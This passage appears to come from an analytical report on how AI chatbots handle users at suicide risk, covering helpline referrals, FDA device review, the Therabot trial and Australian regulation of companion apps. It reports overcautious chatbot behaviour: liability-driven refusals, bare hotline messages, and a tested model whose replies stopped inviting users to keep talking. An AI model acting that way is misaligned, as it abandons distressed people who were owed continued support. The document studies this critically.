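| Talked to a friend, relative or other peer | 18% |
| Went to sleep | 16% |
| Contacted a helpline | None reported |

Ajmani and colleagues count the first three as positive actions, which together make up 60%. One respondent calmed down enough overnight to call their therapist in the morning. Another grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to bed without calling.

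The researchers' conclusion that a chatbot's referrals do not lead people to use helplines is too strong. More than half of the respondents had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one, so most were reluctant before a chatbot suggested it. The study also doesn't report how many received a referral. If all 53 did, the absence of calls is compatible with a true calling rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three. If only 20 did, that limit rises to 15%.

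Even those limits assume a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers who had chosen to use AI. About 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. Anyone who had died or was too ill to write could not take part, and the researchers surveyed nobody under 18. Respondents relied on memory, sometimes of events more than six months earlier, and the researchers didn't ask for transcripts.

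The 60% figure has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many people would have called a therapist or a friend anyway.

### Preparing someone to ask for help

Ajmani and colleagues think many users aren't ready to act on a referral when they receive it. They borrow a model from psychology in which people contemplate a change, prepare for it, and then act. In their view, someone who confides in a chatbot is already contemplating getting help, though they may also be contemplating suicide. The researchers say the chatbot should prepare the user to approach another person while making any harmful action less likely, which they call a "bridge conversation".

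Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot at midnight that she can't go on like this and that her sister is tired of hearing about it. The chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide. She says she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up, but she has no plan and feels safe tonight. The chatbot suggests contacting 988, and she replies that she wouldn't know what to say to a stranger.

The chatbot asks Nadia who has been easy to talk to in the past, where a simpler one might repeat the 988 number. She thinks of Priya, a colleague who once mentioned her own depression, but doesn't want to spoil Priya's evening. Nadia and the chatbot draft a short message asking Priya to go for a walk at lunch, and Nadia decides to send it at eight. The chatbot then offers to rehearse the first minute of a call to 988 in case she feels worse during the night.

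Nadia has now chosen whom to talk to, when, and what to say. She has also told the chatbot about Priya's depression without Priya's consent. Ajmani and colleagues acknowledge that bridge conversations may collect more sensitive information than a refusal would. They recommend that companies keep as little of it as possible and never train models on it.

The researchers developed this idea from the survey and interviews and did not test it. Some respondents had conversations that worked in a similar way, but nobody designed those conversations as bridges or compared them with a plain referral.

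### The case for chatbots as community helpers

The survey's ten researchers and four others argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, March 2026) that some developers design chatbots to limit their own liability. These chatbots will answer a question about feeling less sad but respond to one about feeling suicidal with a refusal or a standard hotline message. This protects users from bad advice, but a teenager disclosing distress for the first time might take the standard message as a rejection and not try again.

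One proposal is that chatbots follow the example of the teachers, religious leaders and peers whom gatekeeper programmes train to respond to a crisis. A chatbot would ask directly about risk, match its response to how serious the risk is, and keep supporting the user before and during a referral. It would look for help the person might accept, such as a local peer group or housing advice, and be open about its limits and how it handles private information.

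The criticism applies more to some products than others. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if it classified a prompt as highly likely to concern suicide or self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic already train their models to keep talking, so for them the proposal mainly concerns how the chatbot should handle the rest of the conversation.

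Seven of the 14 authors worked for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbot, during at least part of the writing, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Two others work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The authors disclose these ties. Microsoft could benefit from the article's recommendation of legal "safe harbors" for developers that follow approved design guidelines, and LivingWorks could benefit from wider interest in community helpers.

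A safe harbour could remove a reason for chatbots to refuse. It could also weaken lawsuits like the Raines', which may force companies to reveal what they knew. A regulator would need evidence that the guidelines keep people safe before offering that protection, and the article has no new data. It cites the survey of 53 people for its claim that users want as much help as possible.

The comparison with community helpers also has limits. A teacher may know the student, notice that she looks unwell and walk with her to the school counsellor, none of which a chatbot can do. Kaveladze and colleagues also note that a chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien friend would seem strange if it suddenly became serious, and equally strange if it handled a crisis in character. They limit the proposal to adults and older adolescents.

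### A model that stopped inviting users to talk

A chatbot can also withdraw without refusing anything. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Sentio University, which trains therapists, and UL Research Institutes ran and funded the study.

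Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message. The therapists put the disclosures into their own words and checked all 829 replies for the five features of a safe reply that Santos and colleagues had used.

The model nearly always expressed empathy and urged the client to seek support, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to keep talking. Invitations became rarer as the conversation continued. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance on the first turn.

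The model got better at acknowledging risk as the conversation continued. On the first turn, it explicitly acknowledged the risk in about 27% of replies to a disclosure of past suicidal thoughts. The odds of acknowledgement then rose by 62% roughly every two turns, so the first increase would take the rate from 27% to about 37%. Sentio University's *New Sentio Research* describes the pattern as a model that "hears you, says something kind, and then closes the door".

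Avoiding the subject of suicide isn't safer than discussing it. Judd and colleagues cite research finding that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, which found that treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it.

The researchers tested only one model, however, and warn that their rates may not apply to others. They used five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors, and only one therapist rated each reply. Because every message added a risk factor, they can't separate the effect of more risk from the effect of a longer conversation. Adding some harmless messages between the disclosures would help. They also didn't study real users, so we don't know whether people felt rejected or stopped seeking help.

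### Crisis lines help people who reach them

Despite the survey's findings, chatbots still have reason to recommend crisis lines. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, including 16 on phone or text services. Callers consistently felt less distressed or suicidal by the end of a call, and people who texted with counsellors showed similar improvements. The exception was a Dutch peer-support forum, where 35% of users felt better but 12% felt worse.

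Most of this evidence is short-term. None of the 16 studies randomly assigned people to use a crisis line or not. People tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway. In a large study of a US crisis chat, two-thirds of suicidal users found it helpful, but only 45% said they were less suicidal by the end.

National data offer some support over a longer period. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports a study of Americans aged 15 to 34 after the 988 number launched in July 2022. There were 35,529 suicides, 4,372 fewer than the 39,901 researchers expected from earlier trends. Deaths fell 18.2% below expectations in the states where answered calls rose most, and 10.6% below in those with low uptake. That pattern would fit the line saving lives, although states differ in other ways too. Health Policy Institute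 of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers couldn't say for certain that 988 was the only cause.

A referral can help only if someone acts on it:

*people helped = people referred × share who make contact × share whom the contact helps*

Suppose a chatbot refers 2,000 suicidal users to a crisis line and 5% (an invented figure) contact it. If 45% of those 100 people become less suicidal, the referral helps 45 people. Doubling either the share who make contact or the line's effectiveness would raise that to 90. But at the 5% rate, the other 1,900 people have only the chatbot that night, so its replies matter even if the crisis line is excellent.

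Referrals from humans also fail often. In one study that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, only 44% of callers a US crisis line referred to mental health care went on to use it. Cost, access and people's attitudes were barriers. A chatbot shouldn't have to persuade everyone in order to count as useful, but its operator should find out how many people follow its referrals.

### When the chatbot should not be the main helper

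Keeping someone talking can itself become a problem. Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT while hiding her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, and she might well have described those conversations as helpful in a survey. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents relied on a chatbot to get out of bed and was too embarrassed to tell anyone. The researchers recommend that chatbots monitor for repeated crises and sustained avoidance of other people, then encourage the user to seek a wider range of support. They acknowledge that no validated measure of this kind of dependence exists yet.

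As a simple first check, an operator could have the chatbot ask Nadia, if she returns the next night, whether she sent Priya the message. If she has drafted five messages in a month and sent none, drafting has become a substitute for contact, and the chatbot should try something else.

Someone who has already hurt themselves, or is about to, needs emergency help immediately. Ajmani and colleagues accept that bridge conversations may be unsuitable in such cases and leave it to future research to determine when they are suitable. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects.

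According to Spahn and colleagues, crisis lines typically contact emergency services only if the danger is imminent or under way and the counsellor can't agree a less intrusive safety plan with the person. A chatbot could apply the same two conditions before moving from conversation to urgently telling the user to call an ambulance. It would be less certain than a counsellor that either condition was met, since it can't hear slurred speech or a second voice in the room. If a user stops replying after describing an immediate danger, a chatbot that can't bring in a human can do nothing more.

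### From a displayed number to a warm handoff

Referral designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the person in crisis.

| Design | What the user still has to do | Outcomes among chatbot users | Closest evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Leave the chat, dial and explain everything to a stranger | None of the 53 survey respondents reported contacting a helpline | Referrals in search results did little to increase helpline use |
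| One-tap call or chat | Tap, then explain everything | None known | About a third of reluctant visitors to a Dutch helpline's website clicked a direct link |
| Bridge conversation | Choose someone and contact them | None for a purpose-built version; after ordinary chats, 38% sought professional care or talked to a peer | A tailored message did not increase clicks on the Dutch link |
| Alert to a chosen contact, as in ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Set it up in advance, then respond to the contact | None known | Most people who received follow-up calls from a US crisis line believed the calls had kept them alive |
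| Warm handoff | Agree to the transfer | None known | Better results than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety |

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial from the Netherlands. The helpline's website offers an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. Most people who take it have severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

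The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were reluctant to make contact to one of two groups. Both groups chose a reason for their reluctance. The control group then received general advice. The other group received a short message addressing the reason they had chosen, most often that their problems weren't serious enough, with quotations from a help-seeker and from counsellors.

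Among those who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the control group clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored group rated themselves slightly more likely to make contact later (2.78 versus 2.55 on a five-point scale). This is weak evidence because people often don't do what they say they will, and the researchers couldn't check who had contacted the anonymous helpline.

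The result is discouraging for bridge conversations, although a fixed message can't respond to someone's doubts as a conversation can. Simple design looks more promising. At the end, everyone had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Even if everyone who dropped out is counted as refusing, 22% chose the helpline, more than twice the usual share who visited the contact page. These people had volunteered for a study and the two measures differ, so the buttons may not explain the whole increase, but a chatbot could add them with very little effort.

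A warm handoff requires the least effort from the user but the most from everyone else. If 5% of the roughly 1.2 million people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week accepted a transfer, counsellors would receive 60,000 extra contacts a week. At 20 minutes each, these would take 20,000 hours, the full 40-hour week of 500 counsellors. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio notes that 988 already faces long-term funding problems, so an AI company that built such a transfer would probably have to help pay for the counsellors.

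State laws that require chatbots to refer suicidal users make it more urgent to find out which design works. A large operator could do so quickly by giving everyone the crisis number and randomly adding a one-tap button or a bridge conversation for some. The crisis line could assign each version its own phone number, which would let it count calls without learning who had used the chatbot. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need approximately:

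*people in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of people who call under each design. To detect a rise from 5% to 8%, the operator would need about 1,055 people in each group. By OpenAI's estimate, that many users discuss suicide with ChatGPT in less than ten minutes.

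## US medical-device review and a clinical trial: evidence before sale

A company that wants to sell software for treating depression in the United States generally must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective. This requirement doesn't apply to general assistants, even if many people use them as therapists. No generative AI product has yet passed this review for a mental health condition. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page on an app company's website, Moen (2026) reports checking the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and finding none.

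### When a chatbot is a medical device

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), software is legally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to a disease. To establish intent, the FDA can look at the company's claims and how it designed and distributes the product.

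Two companies could sell the same chatbot under different rules if they make different claims about it. According to Moen, the FDA's guidance on wellness products, revised in January 2026, covers claims about managing stress but not a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for a middle category of low-risk devices, such as an app that offers a "skill of the day" to patients with a psychiatric diagnosis.

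General assistants usually fall outside the definition of a medical device because their makers offer them for almost any purpose. Sophie Rottenberg's decision to confide in a ChatGPT persona would not by itself make ChatGPT a device. A companion app with a built-in therapist character is a harder case, because its design could be evidence of its maker's intent, regardless of its terms of use.

A test based on intent gives companies a reason to avoid medical claims. At the FDA's November 2025 public hearing, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that wellness chatbots such as Ash can remain low-risk under existing rules. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, replied that wellness and mental health products overlap, and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her argument is stronger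 for suicide risk, because a disclaimer doesn't change the user's condition.

### What the FDA asked its advisers

The hearing was part of a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, ruled general-purpose tools out of scope at the start. FDA staff then described an imaginary product, a chatbot therapist that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. They went on to remove safeguards and widen its use. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the committee's reactions:

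| Imaginary product | Committee's view | Evidence or safeguards it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed to adults for use at home | Could widen access, but with substantial risks | Demanding trials, starting with clinician oversight |
| Sold without a prescription to people already diagnosed | Worth considering only for mild depression | Evidence as strong as for supervised use, and a check that the user has the diagnosis |
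| Sold without a prescription to diagnose and treat depression by itself | Much riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and a way to stop or escalate |
| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | The riskiest of all | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |
| Any version for people aged 21 or under | Riskier than for adults, with strong discomfort about unsupervised use | Large trials involving child specialists, and continuous clinician oversight |

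Law360 reported that the committee's 11 members sat in silence when asked about a chatbot for depressed children. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Bhatt told the FDA.

Members said the main risks included missed or misread signs of harm, invented advice, privacy failures and dependence. They believed current AI can't reliably detect suicidality when diagnosing someone without a clinician. They wanted trials to report the false-negative rate for safety events, which is the share of real emergencies the product misses (1 minus its sensitivity). OpenAI and Anthropic have not published that rate for the detectors in their consumer apps.

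To handle escalation, the committee wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient before prescribing the chatbot and to agree with the patient on a plan in case symptoms got worse. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also suggests a "single tap" button to reach further support, including emergency services where appropriate. With a prescription, someone qualified already knows the patient, which neither a crisis banner nor an alert to a friend can guarantee. But Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that people often ignore frequent alerts, so a detector with many false alarms could undo that advantage.

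Members wanted companies to track declining performance, overuse and symptoms after sale, and to give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. Two speakers from MIT went further and wanted the FDA to make companies provide an interface through which independent researchers could simulate crises. The researchers could then test a crisis detector directly instead of typing into a consumer app and waiting for a banner to appear.

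### What the FDA has done since

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, so Moen is wrong to write that nothing public followed the meeting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposed way of rating risk, which combines how independently a device acts with how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An AI therapist that treated suicidal people without supervision would rate very high on both.

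The FDA's discussion paper suggests testing a device's competence on benchmarks, confirming the results clinically and then monitoring the device in proportion to its risk, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments. The FDA's agenda also includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, with no publication date.

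Some companies can treat patients with products that the FDA has not yet authorised. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the agency may agree not to enforce its premarket requirements for selected products used in a new Medicare payment programme. It may also relax the rules on informed consent and ethics review. The products must accompany treatment supervised by a clinician and must not pose a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects companies to collect data and eventually apply for authorisation.

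MedTech Dive reported in August that two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, had joined the FDA pilot. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* reports that clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over.

SonderMind's app is not meant for suicidal people. That protects them from an unproven product, but the pilot will therefore produce little evidence about how the app handles suicidal users, even though a patient may become suicidal after starting. The FDA suggests that applicants submit performance goals and a plan for analysing outcomes, but its list doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, it will be hard to tell how many patients would have recovered anyway.

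### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, has been tested in a randomised controlled trial. Its developers first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work, told the FDA's committee that these versions gave unsafe or ineffective replies. His team then had experts write new training conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The developers changed the product's basic design before patients used it, as safety by design requires.

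Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, describe the trial, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. The researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. After eight weeks, average symptom scores had fallen in both groups:

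| Condition | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 7.93 points | 4.22 points | 3.71 points |
| Generalised anxiety | 3.18 points | 1.11 points | 2.07 points |
| Risk of an eating disorder | 10.23 points | 3.70 points | 6.53 points |

Each condition has its own scale, so the rows can't be compared with one another.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in eating concerns among people who used Therabot. Depression scores also fell among people on the waiting list, by more than half as much as in the Therabot group, so the full 51% can't be attributed to Therabot. The difference between the groups was still large.

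People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and people who receive a new treatment often improve because they expect to. The FDA notes that this placebo response is high in behavioural health. Trials therefore typically use a sham treatment that matches the real one in everything except the therapy. For Therabot, the sham might be an equally friendly chatbot that avoids therapeutic techniques.

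The waiting list is a defensible comparison because almost 75% of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Their realistic alternative to Therabot was nothing. The trial is good evidence that offering Therabot, with its staff, is better than offering nothing for eight weeks, but it can't show whether the therapy itself made the difference.

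### What the staff did

When Therabot's classifier detected a possible crisis, the app displayed a button for contacting emergency or crisis services. Staff also read all messages in near real time and assessed participants' risk when necessary. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over participants' safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

The treatment in this trial was therefore Therabot plus a team monitoring it. If a company sold the same software without the team, it would be selling something the trial didn't test. Because staff intervened, the symptom scores can't show whether all 15 participants would have been fine without help or whether one would have died.

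Keeping the same oversight at scale would be difficult. At the trial's rate, a million users would need about 141,500 safety interventions over eight weeks, or about 17,700 a week, on top of the work of reading every message. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Digital Health Insights that no generative AI agent, including Therabot, was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health.

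Researchers could reduce oversight in steps. They could first record whether the classifier had flagged each emergency before staff acted, which would measure its miss rate without leaving anyone unprotected. They would need data on many more emergencies than the 15 in Therabot's trial, because even if the classifier had caught all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%.

A later trial could randomly assign users to different levels of oversight. Staff might read every message immediately for one group, but only flagged messages immediately for the other, leaving the rest until the next day. This would come close to the comparison the FDA's committee wanted, in which an autonomous product has to perform as well as one with human involvement.

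### Why a trial this size can't measure deaths

Suppose people with these conditions have a 0.1% risk of dying by suicide in a year, about seven times the rate in the US population as a whole. The number of deaths to expect among Therabot's users would be:

*106 people × 0.001 a year × 8/52 of a year ≈ 0.016*

Researchers would have to run about 60 such trials to expect one death among the users. We would therefore expect no deaths in any one trial whether the chatbot halves the risk of suicide, doubles it or leaves it unchanged.

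| Effect on a yearly risk of 0.1% | People needed in each group, followed for a year |
|---|---|
| Doubles it to 0.2% | About 23,500 |
| Halves it to 0.05% | About 47,000 |

These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that excludes people with a suicide plan or a recent attempt would need to be larger still, because fewer participants would die. This is one reason to follow the committee's advice and exclude as few people as possible.

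Smaller trials can measure suicidal thoughts, attempts and missed emergencies, all of which are more common than deaths. Regulators have to study deaths mainly through monitoring after sale, when many more people are using the product. This monitoring usually lacks a randomised comparison group, so it may be unclear whether the chatbot caused or prevented a death.

### Re-testing after an update

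A trial tests one version of a chatbot, but developers can replace the underlying model before the results are out. Anthropic published test reports on two new Claude models within three weeks in September 2026, while Therabot's trial lasted more than twice that long.

The FDA's main answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each of those changes. For adaptive products, the FDA would look at the limits on automatic updates, how the company will track performance, and how it will tell users what has changed. Such a plan could work for a revised crisis message or a new classifier threshold. It is much less convincing for a new underlying model, which may change every reply in ways nobody listed beforehand.

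Many companies also rent their models from a larger developer. The FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility that the developer could file information about its model with the agency for other companies to use in their submissions. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The company selling the therapy product would still have to show that it was safe and effective.

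Speakers at the committee's meeting disagreed about who should repeat the tests. Jacobson wanted developers to do it, with the FDA auditing their process. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies involved, while Zuckerman doubted that the understaffed FDA could evaluate constantly changing products. Independent testing makes most sense for crisis responses, because simulated conversations are cheap enough to repeat after every update. A company could run new clinical trials only when it introduces a new underlying model or a new kind of therapy.

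### Should general chatbots face the same review?

The best argument for extending the review is that people in crisis already use these products. Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices because teenagers and young adults rely on them for support without evidence that the companions are safe. The current rules require evidence from a small company that sets out to treat depression but not from the maker of a general assistant with a billion users.

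But full device review would fit general assistants badly, because a trial needs a defined condition and outcome, and nobody can run one for everything people ask ChatGPT. The cost would also favour the largest companies. Small developers told the committee that they already struggle with the expense and length of FDA review. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. Its members have an interest in lighter rules, but delay would also affect patients. Jacobson says the United States has, on average, one available provider for every 1,600 people with depression or anxiety.

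Years of review would give companies another reason, besides fear of liability, to have their assistants answer any mention of suicide with only a phone number.

A narrower review would avoid much of this. The FDA already regulates software by function, so it could in principle examine how an assistant responds to a crisis without reviewing how it helps with homework. The company would have to show how many emergencies its detector misses, repeat the test after each update and report serious harm, as device manufacturers already must. It wouldn't need to run a trial of whether the assistant cures depression, because it doesn't claim that the assistant does. Congress might have to change the law first, since an assistant designed to respond safely to a suicidal user is not obviously intended to treat that user.

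Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen also warned that once the FDA authorises an autonomous product, its maker may use the authorisation to defend itself against claims from people the product has harmed. Families like the Raines could then find it harder to sue, even if the authorisation rested on a trial too small to have detected a single death.

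## Australia: industry codes and compulsory questions to companion services

US device law depends on the maker's intent, while Australia's rules depend more on what a chatbot can generate and whether children are likely to use it. A companion app can therefore fall under Australia's rules without making any medical claim.

Besides its safety by design guidance, the regulator, eSafety, has two legal tools. Industry codes set binding requirements for online services. The Basic Online Safety Expectations set out reasonable steps the government expects services to take, and allow eSafety to compel a company to answer questions about its safeguards. In October 2025, eSafety used this power to question four companion services.

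### How the codes apply to a chatbot

Industry associations draft the codes, and the regulator registers a code only if satisfied that the code provides "appropriate community safeguards". According to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots*, the regulator told the industry in July 2024 to develop stronger protections for children, and registered the codes covering chatbots in September 2025. They took effect on 9 March 2026. The codes are meant to keep under-18s away from material that is legal for adults, such as pornography and content that encourages suicide.

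Most standalone companion apps come under eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025). Companion chatbots inside social media need their own risk assessment under eSafety's *Social Media Services (Core Features) Online Safety Code* (2026).

The code for standalone apps covers any AI service that can generate restricted material, unless its controls make the risk of generating it immaterial. A general assistant with strong controls could therefore fall outside this category. A company whose service is covered must assess how likely Australian children are to use it to generate each of five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual content, self-harm material, high-impact violence and instructions for violence. High risk puts the service in Tier 1 for that material, moderate risk in Tier 2 and low risk in Tier 3.

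The company makes this assessment itself, but it needs a written method, people with relevant expertise and a record of its reasons. It has to consider users' likely ages, how many children have active accounts, planned changes to the product and published guidance on safety by design. Its duties then depend on the tier:

| Duty | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Required before a user can reach the service or generate the material, where feasible and practicable | Required only if the company doesn't adopt the controls and testing below |
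| Controls on what the chatbot generates | None specified | Systems that prevent the restricted material, unless the company checks ages |
| Testing | Test and monitor the age checks | Regularly test the model and promptly fix faults, unless the company checks ages |
| Staff | Enough skilled people to oversee safety | Enough skilled people to oversee safety |
| Support information | A dedicated place on the service that includes contacts for counselling | None specified |
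| Changes to the product | Before a change that would significantly raise the risk, look for features that could reduce it | Tell eSafety about significant changes |
| Reports | Explain compliance when eSafety asks | Explain compliance when eSafety asks |

Tier 3 services have none of these duties, though they must repeat the assessment if a change would move them into a higher tier.

A Tier 1 company can meet its main duty by checking users' ages, without testing what its model writes. An age check would protect a 16-year-old like Adam Raine only if it worked. It would do very little for a suicidal adult like Sophie Rottenberg, who would get a page of contacts.

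The duty to provide support information is also limited, because a company can satisfy it with a help page. The measures for AI services don't require the chatbot to offer help when someone discloses suicidal thoughts, so a teenager who does this may get no referral. By contrast, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, search engines must show a referral to a mental health service as the first result of a search related to suicide.

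If a company breaks a code, eSafety can direct it to comply. A company that ignores the direction can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

### The questions of October 2025

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. A company that failed to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Inman Grant, the commissioner, said the companies had to show how they were designing their services "to prevent harm, not just respond to it".

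The questions covered July to September 2025, before the chatbot codes took effect. The regulator, eSafety, published its summary of the answers in March 2026 as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. Alongside it, eSafety released early results from a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. It found that 8% had used an AI companion, equivalent to about 200,000 children nationally. Character.AI was the most popular, at 5%. The figures for Chub AI (0.4%) and Nomi (0.3%) represent about eight and six children in the survey.

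| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None robust; banned or suspended underage users it found | None robust; took no action against underage users | None robust; banned or suspended underage users it found | None robust; banned or suspended underage users it found |
| Detection of self-harm in users' messages | Classifiers and keyword lists on all models | Tools on 33% of models, none on 22% | None | Tools on 50% of models, but not its proprietary one |
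| Referral to help | When a message matched a list of terms | None, according to eSafety; Chai said a backup model gave resources | None | None |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | None | None dedicated, out of seven employees |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find faults) | Regular, on all models in use | Before release and regularly afterwards | Some models; made no changes as a result | Some models; held back those that failed on self-harm |

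The remaining Chai models were either outside the scope of the question or run by a partner, which Chai said checked users' messages.

To check users' ages, the four companies relied on users to state their age truthfully, on app store ratings, or on both. At the time, Apple's store applied its age limits only if a parent had switched on parental controls. eSafety concluded that none of the companies had any meaningful age checks.

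### What the answers reveal about self-harm

Character.AI had the most safeguards, but it used a list of terms related to suicide and self-harm to trigger referrals, which could miss indirect statements. In the version for under-18s, a classifier also checked the chatbot's replies and could trigger a referral.

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is positive, negative or neutral and might detect a conversation taking a bad turn. None of the four used it. Chai called it unsuitable for "fiction storytelling" and said it classified the user's intent instead. Chai has a point, since a story can be miserable when its writer is not, and a person who has decided on suicide may write calmly. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to notice distress without a separate tool. Tests with simulated users support only half of that argument, because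 the models in them usually noticed distress but often did too little about it.

To judge either company's alternative, an outsider would need to know how much risk it misses. eSafety asked for the error rate of every tool and got almost nothing usable:

- Chub AI had no error rates.
- Nomi had once had figures for some tools but no longer recorded them.
- Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low.
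- Character.AI said it measured precision and recall, but the published summary contains no figures.

A company that doesn't know how often its detector fails can't choose a sensible threshold or tell whether an update has made the detector worse.

User reports don't fill the gap. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI's terms of service didn't mention self-harm, so a report about it couldn't count as a breach. A stranger may see and report a worrying post on a social network, but no stranger sees a private chat, and a user in crisis is unlikely to report a companion they depend on.

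The answers also show that all the companies except Chub AI used people's chats to train their models further. The three that did said they filtered this data for self-harm. If a filter missed a conversation in which a chatbot had encouraged a suicidal user, the company could be training its next model to do the same.

### What the companies changed or disputed

Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed open-ended chat for those under 18. It also said it was developing a way to detect negative emotions and intervene in a crisis.

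On 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect, Chai stopped offering free chat in Australia. Requiring a subscription may deter some children, but it doesn't establish anyone's age, since a teenager may have a bank card or use a parent's. Chai also said it was introducing a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm.

Nomi promised further age checks. After the period covered by the notice, it added a hidden instruction telling every companion not to encourage self-harm. Anthropic's tests suggest that such instructions can make a large difference, but the Australian summary doesn't include results for Nomi's instruction.

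Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, according to eSafety's own report. This was two weeks before eSafety sent the notices, although eSafety presented the withdrawal as a result of them. Earlier contact with the regulator or the registration of the codes in September may have prompted the decision. Before leaving, Chub AI had blocked explicit companions for Australian users and displayed a message advising them to "use a VPN", which hides a user's location.

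eSafety and Chai disagreed most clearly about referrals. eSafety found that Chai didn't direct users to help when it detected self-harm. Chai said that when its classifier flagged such a message, a different model answered and provided "resources and de-escalation". Perhaps the model offered sympathy without naming a service, or perhaps eSafety overlooked part of Chai's answer to its questions. A single test conversation could have done much to help settle this.

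### Enforcement since March 2026

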